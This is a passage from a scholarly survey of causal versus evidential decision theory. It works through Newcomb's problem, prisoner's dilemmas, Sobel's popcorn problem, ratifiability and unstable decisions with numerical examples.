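To show that riches can also count against evidential theory, Wells needed a case where everyone has the same opportunities. In his example, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. The agent can take the box for free or, pointlessly, pay $3,000 for it. A predictor has forecast which the agent will do, and controls a light. The light is on if there is a cheque and the forecast was "free", and off if there is a bill and the forecast was "pay". Otherwise a second coin toss decides. The agent may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 not to look. If the predictor is perfectly reliable, evidential theory values the choices after looking as follows:

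| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for the box | $3,000 | −$3,667 |
| Take it for free | $2,667 | −$4,000 |

Evidential theorists who look at the light will therefore pay for the box whether the light is on or off, and lose $2,000 on average. Foreseeing this, they pay $2,000 not to look and then take the box for free, for an average loss of $1,000. Causal theorists look at the light, take the box for free anyway, and gain $1,000 on average. This time the contents of the box can't explain the difference, because the same fair coin determines them for everyone.

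Ahmed replied in 2020 that the comparison is still unfair because the two kinds of agent expect to make different choices later, so they are in different situations when they decide whether to look. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, answers that the same complaint would apply to Newcomb's problem, where one-boxers expect to find a million and two-boxers expect an empty box. If such differences make a comparison unfair, the original argument against two-boxers fails as well.

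Weatherson also offers a game to which Ahmed's complaint does not apply. The player sees the result of a fair coin toss and announces "up" or "down". A demon who has not seen the coin then guesses how it landed, using the announcement and an extremely reliable prediction of the player's strategy. If these tell the demon nothing, it guesses at random. The player's payoffs are:

| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
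|---|---|---|
| Heads, up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, down | 0 | 44 |

Everyone says "up" after heads. After tails, an evidential theorist says "down" and can expect 44, because the demon will have foreseen it and will guess correctly. But this strategy also lets the demon know when the coin has landed heads, so the player gets only 40 after heads and averages 42. Gallow's version of causal decision theory recommends "up" after tails too. The demon then learns nothing about the coin, and the player averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127.

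Weatherson is criticizing the argument from riches itself. He does not treat the result as a victory for causal theories in general, because some other causal theories agree with evidential theory in this game. If the payoff of 400 were less than 60, evidential theorists would be richer, even though that payoff has no bearing on what to say after tails, the only point where the two theories disagree. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, likewise concludes that riches in Newcomb's problem do not vindicate evidential theory, because its success does not generalize.

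These results support Sobel's distinction between maximizing and prospering. They show that an evidential theorist needs some other reason for taking one box, but they are not an argument for taking both. Weatherson leaves open whether the argument from riches could support a different sort of theory, such as the one Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares defended in 2020.

### Is the prisoner's dilemma a Newcomb problem?

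Two-boxers also have to show that their dispute matters outside stories about predictors. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argues that it arises in a familiar kind of conflict. Two prisoners in separate cells must each decide whether to confess. With years in prison as negative values, one prisoner's payoffs might be:

| | Other confesses | Other stays silent |
|---|---|---|
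| Confess | −4 | 0 |
| Stay silent | −10 | −1 |

Confessing is the dominant act because it shortens a prisoner's sentence by six years if the other confesses and by one year if the other stays silent. Yet if both confess, each serves four years, whereas each would serve only one if both stayed silent.

Lewis reaches his conclusion by removing inessential details from Newcomb's problem. The prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice has no effect on it. Nobody even needs to make a prediction, provided that the million depends on some process that could have been used to predict the choice. Watching a replica of the agent face the same choice would be such a process, and even a poor replica has some predictive power. In the prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner is a replica of this kind for the other, so each faces a Newcomb problem in which the other's choice takes the place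 of the prediction.

How alike the prisoners must be for the two theories to conflict depends on the payoffs. Let r be the agent's credence that the other will do the same as the agent, given either choice. Evidential theory then gives:

- Stay silent: r × (−1) + (1 − r) × (−10) = 9r − 10
- Confess: r × (−4) + (1 − r) × 0 = −4r

Silence has the higher value only if r exceeds 10/13, or about 0.77. At r = 0.9, silence is worth −1.9 and confessing −3.6, so evidential theory recommends silence while causal theory recommends confessing. At r = 0.6, silence is worth −4.6 and confessing −2.4, so both theories recommend confessing. Lewis used the sums of money from Newcomb's problem, for which the threshold is barely above one half.

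Sobel accepted that some prisoner's dilemmas are Newcomb problems, including those between psychological twins, who think alike and know it. But in a 1985 paper he denied that all are. Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, reconstructs his argument, which is that when prisoners are nearly certain they will act alike, it matters why. Suppose that I have credence 0.99 that I will confess and, on separate grounds, credence 0.99 that you will. My credence that we will act alike is then about 0.98. But my staying silent would be no evidence that you will too, so my credence that you will confess would remain 0.99. Evidential theory values silence at −9.91 and confessing at −3.96, so it agrees with causal theory that I should confess.

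Badici accepts that such cases exist but denies that they refute Lewis. He argues that Lewis's replicas reason alike, whereas Sobel's prisoners need only be likely to make the same choice. Lewis also allowed that a case where the two theories agree "might legitimately be called a version of Newcomb's Problem", since it has the same structure. The disagreement is therefore partly about what to call a Newcomb problem. If the term means a problem in which the two theories conflict, Sobel is right, and his argument gives a useful test, which is whether the agent's own choice would be evidence of the other's.

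José Luis Bermúdez made a stronger objection in 2013. He argued that if the prisoners are nearly certain to choose alike, they cannot take seriously the two outcomes in which only one confesses, so they are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. Badici answers that Lewis never required near-certainty. With the payoffs above, the theories already conflict at r = 0.8, when there is still a one in five chance that the prisoners will choose differently.

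Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, later examined what would make Newcomb's problem a prisoner's dilemma. The predictor must have preferences too, and both parties must prefer the outcome where the agent takes one box as predicted to the one where the agent takes both as predicted. A predictor who cares only about being right lacks this preference, but one who also wants people to leave the $1,000 behind has it. Sobel suggested that this might allow "cooperative reasoning" in some versions of the problem. Hurley (1991), in *Newcomb's problem, prisoners' dilemma, and collective action*, uses the same idea to explain why people are tempted to take one box. Two prisoners acting together can bring about an outcome that is better for both. People may naturally assume that they and the predictor have a similar joint power, though Hurley thinks this assumption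 is unwarranted.

### What causal maximizers lose and what they can secure

Agents who maximize expected value in the causal sense can sometimes avoid these losses by acting earlier. If an agent knows that Newcomb's problem is coming, cultivating a disposition to take one box can be rational under causal theory, because the disposition would cause a favourable prediction. Sobel devoted a chapter of *Taking Chances* to useful intentions of this kind. Such an intention can be worth having even though the later act is still irrational under the theory, but an agent who expects to be rational may find it hard to form. Coercion, the subject of the book's oldest essay, can help in the prisoner's dilemma. If confessing carried an extra penalty worse than six years in prison, silence would be the dominant act, and neither prisoner would have to suffer the penalty.

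Even agents with shared interests may need such help. In *Coordination and Hyperrationality* (2018), Paul Weirich borrows Sobel's term "hyperrational" for agents who are rational in the sense used in game theory, and agrees that they may fail to coordinate. Two drivers may both want to keep to the same side of the road, for example, but rationality alone does not determine which side. Repeating a game may not help either. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds, maximizers will confess in the last round, so they gain nothing by staying silent in the round before, and so on back to the first. Rabinowicz names Sobel as one of the first to examine seriously what this reasoning, called backward induction, has to assume. It seems to require that players would still expect each other to maximize even after a round of silence, which the argument rules out. Otherwise, a player might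 stay silent early on in the hope that the other will do the same.

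## Must a rational decision be one the agent would stand by once it is made?

Some evidential theorists agreed with Sobel that one should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but wanted to reach that answer without causal notions. Ellery Eells kept Jeffrey's rule and argued that a sufficiently self-aware agent who applies it will take both boxes. Jeffrey himself proposed a different rule. Sobel answered both in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, using a case with no dominant act.

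### Eells's defence

In Newcomb's problem, something about the agent must make the choice predictable. Eells assumed that in a rational agent this factor influences the choice through the agent's beliefs and desires. An agent who knows their own beliefs and desires therefore already has all the evidence about the prediction that the choice could supply. In the same way, a falling barometer is evidence of a storm, but adds nothing for someone who has already measured the air pressure. The agent's credence that the opaque box contains the million is then the same given either act, so by Jeffrey's rule, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one.

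Philosophers call this the "metatickle" defence. A tickle would be a felt sign of whatever underlies the choice, and a metatickle is the agent's knowledge of their own beliefs and desires. In one version the agent acquires this knowledge in stages. They calculate the desirability of each act, notice which act they now lean towards, treat that as new evidence and recalculate until the results stop changing.

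Lewis objected that people who do not know their own minds also need a theory of rational choice. Sobel's objection is more radical. He grants that deliberation removes the misleading correlation, but argues that even then evidential theory is sure to give the right answer only if the rational act is dominant.

### The popcorn problem

Someone in a cinema would love some popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out, so they have decided not to go. They are also nearly sure that the word "POPCORN!!!" flashes on the screen, too briefly to notice consciously, when and only when there is popcorn. They think that they are highly suggestible and that they will change their mind and go only if the signal influences them. Going would therefore be strong evidence that there is popcorn, but it would not cause there to be any.

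Sobel gave only rough values, but exact numbers make the case easier to follow. Suppose the agent's credence in popcorn is 0.05 overall, 0.95 given that they go and 0.0125 given that they stay. These figures imply that the agent's credence that they will go is 0.04.

| | Popcorn | No popcorn | Evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 10 | −10 | 9 | −9 |
| Stay | −2 | 0 | −0.025 | −0.1 |

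The evidential value of going is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−10) = 9, while its causal value is 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × (−10) = −9. Neither act dominates, since going is better if there is popcorn and staying is better if there is none. Sobel thinks staying is plainly the rational choice for someone who is nearly sure there is no popcorn.

Repeated evidential deliberation makes matters worse. The first calculation favours going, and the agent knows that they maximize desirability, so they become more confident that they will go. If the conditional credences stay the same, their credence in popcorn rises to 0.48 when they are 50% sure of going and to 0.94 when they are 99% sure. If the correlation then disappears, as Eells says it will, leaving a credence of 0.94 given either act, going is worth 8.8 and staying −1.88. The agent goes to the lobby having learned nothing about the vendor's supplies except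 what they inferred from their own calculations.

With these final credences, causal theory would recommend going too, so the dispute is about whether the agent should have acquired them. Eells replied to Sobel in *The Popcorn Problem* (1989), denying that the case is a counterexample to evidential theory or to his own account of how probabilities change during deliberation.

The signal is a weak point in Sobel's story. An agent who is going because of a calculation can see that this is why, so their going should no longer be much evidence of a signal. But Sobel noted that the same credences could have a different basis. The manager might reliably predict who will want popcorn and stock it accordingly. Such a manager could also foresee the calculation.

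This version avoids the difficulty but makes Sobel's verdict less obvious. If the manager predicts how people reason, someone who finds that their own reasoning leads to the lobby has learned something about the stock, and perhaps should become more confident that there is popcorn. The popcorn problem shows that removing the correlation is not enough to make evidential theory agree with the causal verdict given the agent's original credences, but it is less clear that a fully reflective agent should keep those credences.

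### Does Huttegger's model escape the problem?

Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, makes Eells's idea more precise. He starts from a model by Skyrms in which the agent's credence that they will take both boxes rises while that act has the higher desirability and falls while it has the lower. Skyrms showed that such an agent can get stuck before becoming certain of what they will do. As they grow more confident that they will take one box, the correlation between choice and prediction weakens, until the two acts have the same desirability. Deliberation then stops, with the agent almost sure that they will take one box.

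Huttegger sees no reason for a rational agent to stop deliberating while the correlation remains. In his model, the agent's credences in the million given each act move closer together until they are equal. Taking both boxes then has the higher desirability, and the agent ends up certain to take both.

Huttegger works this out for Newcomb's problem, where the value at which the two credences meet does not matter, but it does matter in the popcorn problem. If the credence in popcorn is p given either act, going is worth 20p − 10 and staying is worth −2p, so going is better whenever p is above 5/11 (about 0.45). If the original credences of 0.95 and 0.0125 move towards each other at the same speed, they meet at about 0.48 and the agent goes. The agent would stay if they met at 0.05, but the model's general conditions do not require them to meet there.

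Huttegger limits his reconciliation to agents who act with "integrity", meaning that their choice depends only on their credences, their values and the decision rule they accept. Someone who expects a subliminal signal to influence them does not meet this condition, so the model does not cover Sobel's original story. The agent in the manager version could meet it, since the manager might predict the choice from the agent's credences, values and decision rule. In that version, the model still allows deliberation to end with the agent going.

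### Jeffrey's rule

Jeffrey's new rule was to make ratifiable decisions, or to "choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen". He distinguished a decision from the act, because someone can decide on one act and, through some mishap, do another. To apply the rule, an agent supposes that they have made a final decision and asks whether the chosen act still looks at least as good as the alternatives.

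Sobel makes this precise. Let A* be the decision to do A. The desirability of an act B, given that decision, is an average of the values of the possible worlds where B is done:

Des(B | A*) = Σ P(w | B & A*) × V(w)

The sum is over possible worlds w, and each weight is the agent's credence in w given both the decision to do A and the act B. If the agent has some credence that they will decide on A, then A is ratifiable if and only if, for every alternative B:

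Des(A | A*) ≥ Des(B | A*)

Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem with a 99% reliable predictor has decided to take both boxes. Their credence that the million is there is 0.01, and it stays at 0.01 if they think a slip in carrying out the decision would have nothing to do with the prediction. Taking both boxes then has a desirability of $11,000, against $10,000 for taking one, so taking both is ratifiable. If the agent has instead decided to take one box, the credence is 0.99. Taking one is then worth $990,000 and taking both $991,000, so taking one is not ratifiable.

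In the popcorn problem, the agent's credences after a decision depend on what they think could stop them from carrying it out. After deciding to go, they might fail to go because a truck hits them or they have a stroke. Neither has anything to do with popcorn, so their credence in popcorn would remain about 0.95 even if they failed to go. If they decide to stay but go anyway, the natural explanation is that the signal overrode their decision. After deciding to stay, their credence in popcorn is therefore still about 0.95 given that they go, and about 0.0125 given that they stay.

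A causal comparison uses the same credence in popcorn for both acts after each supposed decision. This is about 0.95 after a decision to go and about 0.0125 after a decision to stay, assuming that the agent is almost sure to do what they decide. The approximate values are:

| Supposed decision and comparison | Going | Staying |
|---|---|---|
| Decided to go, Jeffrey's comparison | 9 | −1.9 |
| Decided to go, causal comparison | 9 | −1.9 |
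| Decided to stay, Jeffrey's comparison | 9 | −0.025 |
| Decided to stay, causal comparison | −9.75 | −0.025 |

Under Jeffrey's rule, going is ratifiable and staying is not, so the agent should go. If acts are compared causally, both are ratifiable, so even the causal version of the test does not determine which to choose. The agent's actual credence of 0.05 that there is popcorn favours staying.

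### Slips and dominance

By 1983 Jeffrey no longer thought that his rule solves all such problems, because the philosopher Bas van Fraassen had suggested a variant of the prisoner's dilemma that it gets wrong. In the ordinary version, Jeffrey's rule recommends confessing if each prisoner thinks their own slips are unrelated to the other's behaviour. Van Fraassen supposed instead that whatever might stop one prisoner from carrying out a decision to confess would probably stop the other too. After deciding to confess, a prisoner would then take their own silence as a sign that the other was silent. With the payoffs used earlier, silence has a desirability of nearly −1 and confessing nearly −4. Silence is therefore ratifiable and confessing is not, even though confessing is the dominant act.

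Sobel agreed that the case is possible, which is enough to refute the rule, but he doubted Jeffrey's suggestion that it is more plausible than the ordinary version. A change of mind doesn't count as a slip, because the supposed decision is final. The slip would have to come from an event such as a stroke, which might prevent a confession, or a secret dose of a truth drug, which might cause one. It is hard to see why a prisoner would expect such things to happen to both prisoners or to neither. Sobel considered the popcorn problem a more decisive objection because Jeffrey's rule fails there under natural assumptions.

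In 1986, Eells and Elliott Sober tried to exclude cases like van Fraassen's. They held that an agent facing a proper decision should regard the direction of any slip as random with respect to the outcome. In their view, standards of rational choice hardly apply if the agent thinks outside influences will make the act fit the correlation whatever the agent decides. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, replies that this is true only in extreme cases. Slips can be related to the outcome without making any act inevitable, and then the agent still needs advice. The same reply keeps the popcorn problem from being excluded, since someone who thinks a signal might override their decision can still have good reason to make it.

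Sobel traced both attempts to Nozick's emphasis on dominance. Once the conflict was between two kinds of expected utility, the dominance of taking both boxes was incidental. Sobel thought that if people had noticed this and promptly constructed cases without a dominant act, they would probably never have tried either remedy. His diagnosis fits how the remedies work, since both are meant to make the agent's credences about the world independent of the act. That independence is enough for a dominant act to come out best, but when no act is dominant, the best act also depends on what those credences are.

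In 1991 Sobel added that ideal evidential and causal maximizers would hope for different things in some problems about other people's acts, and in some that involve no acts at all. For example, someone watching a friend face Newcomb's problem cannot remove the correlation between the friend's choice and the contents of the boxes by examining their own deliberation. This difference in hopes matters if a theory of rational choice should fit into a wider theory of what it is rational to want.

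### Stability within causal theory

Sobel rejected ratifiability as a way to rescue evidential theory, but he thought stable decisions were of lasting interest. In *Maximization, Stability of Decision, and Actions in Accordance with Reason*, Sobel (1990) starts from the idea that rational actions reflect an agent's beliefs and preferences in an orderly way. The difficulty is to say which beliefs and preferences matter, and how. He separates two disputes. One is over whether to use the agent's attitudes just before the act or at the time of the act. The other is over whether a rational act must maximize expected utility or be one for which a decision would be stable.

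In the popcorn problem, whether going maximizes causal value depends on whether we use the agent's attitudes just before the act or at the time of the act. Just before acting, the agent has credence 0.05 that there is popcorn, and staying has the higher causal value. If they go anyway, they know at the time of the act that they are going, so their credence that there is popcorn is 0.95 and going has the higher value. If they stay, staying has the higher value at both times. So whichever act the agent does, it maximizes causal value by their attitudes at the time of the act.

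The second dispute is clearest in an example by Eells and Harper that Armendt discusses. An agent must choose A, B or C, and a very accurate predictor has forecast only whether the agent will choose C. The payoffs are:

| | Forecast: C | Forecast: not C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

Let p be the agent's credence that the forecast was C. The causal values are 1 + 4p for A, 3 − p for B and 2 + 2p for C. B is best if p is below 1/3, C is best between 1/3 and 1/2, and A is best above 1/2. But only B is ratifiable. An agent who decides on A becomes nearly sure that the forecast was "not C", so B then looks better. An agent who decides on C becomes nearly sure that the forecast was C, so A then looks better.

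Eells and Harper thought that B is the right choice whatever p is at the start, and that causal theory therefore needs a supplement. Eells wanted the agent to take account of metatickles, and Harper wanted a test for ratifiability. Weirich (1986) takes a similar view in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, interpreting the rule of maximizing expected utility as already requiring a ratifiable option.

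Armendt disagrees. If p is 0.7, A is worth 3.8, C 3.4 and B 2.3, and he thinks the agent should choose A. He accepts that agents should use what they learn while deliberating, but causal theory already allows for that, since they can recalculate with their new credences. He sees no flaw in the theory if agents with different information choose differently. He also doubts that learning from deliberation must lead to B.

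A calculation supports this doubt. Suppose that p always equals the agent's credence that they will choose C. If p starts at 0.7, A looks best, so the agent becomes less confident of choosing C. Once p falls below 1/2, C looks best and p rises again. The agent may end up undecided between A and C, each worth 3, while B is worth only 2.5. Harper's test for ratifiability would still select B, so the test does more than make the agent think for longer.

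Eells and Harper can point out that the agent knows in advance that they would want to take back a decision for A. With an accurate predictor, A will probably bring only 1, whereas B will probably bring 3. But a causal theorist doesn't accept that B is worth choosing because it is a sign of a better payoff. In *Stable and Retrievable Options*, Rabinowicz (1989) calls acting on demands for stability a form of "wishful acting". He had once thought that stability gives an agent some reason to choose an option, but had concluded in a 1988 paper that it gives none.

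Rabinowicz also shows that such demands conflict with a principle of indifference, on which two acts are equally choiceworthy if they would lead to the same outcomes in every state. Suppose the agent could also choose D, which pays exactly what B pays, but the predictor always mistakes people who will choose D for people who will choose C. Deciding on D would make A look better, so the decision would be unstable. A rule that requires stability would therefore permit B and forbid D, even though both would pay the same whatever the forecast was. This is a strong reason to side with Armendt, at least for an agent who has to act on their present credences.

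### Later work on unstable decisions

The debate revived in 2007, when Andy Egan described an assassin who knows that shooting would be evidence of a brain lesion that ruins one's aim. Suppose a hit is worth 10, a miss −10 and not shooting 0, and the assassin's credence in having the lesion is 0.2 overall, 0.9 given shooting and 0.1 given not shooting. Shooting has a causal value of 6, so causal decision theory recommends it. But the value of shooting falls to −8 if the assassin decides to shoot and rises to 8 if the assassin decides not to, so neither act is ratifiable. In the popcorn problem, by contrast, each decision makes the chosen act look better.

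Egan took such cases to be counterexamples to causal theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce replied that rational deliberation may end with probabilities for several acts rather than with a single act. With the figures above, the assassin would end with credence 0.5 in shooting, which makes both acts worth 0. Arntzenius thinks that regretting the resulting act would count against its rationality, but Joyce disagrees. Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood object that deliberation should settle on an option. Huttegger notes that Armendt, in later work, allows a rational agent to stop deliberating early if costs or other constraints require it.

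Gallow and David Barnett instead measure how ratifiable each act is. In a choice between two acts, they suppose that the agent has decided on each act in turn, and subtract the other act's causal value from that act's own. They prefer the act with the larger difference. In the popcorn problem, the difference is 9 − (−1.9) = 10.9 for going and −0.025 − (−9.75) = 9.725 for staying, so on this proposal the agent should go for popcorn that they are nearly sure is not there. Sobel thought this verdict plainly wrong. Jack Spencer has raised the related objection that the proposal sometimes forbids an act that the agent will do and that has better prospects than any alternative.

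Abandoning the proposal would not restore agreement, since the assassin still has no ratifiable act. In 2024, Rhys Borchert and Spencer argued that solutions to unstable problems are hard to reconcile with taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and Gallow argued that any theory that removes instability must also reject the sure-thing principle, a form of dominance reasoning. A causal theorist who wants every rational decision to be stable may therefore have to give up some of the reasoning that favoured taking both boxes.
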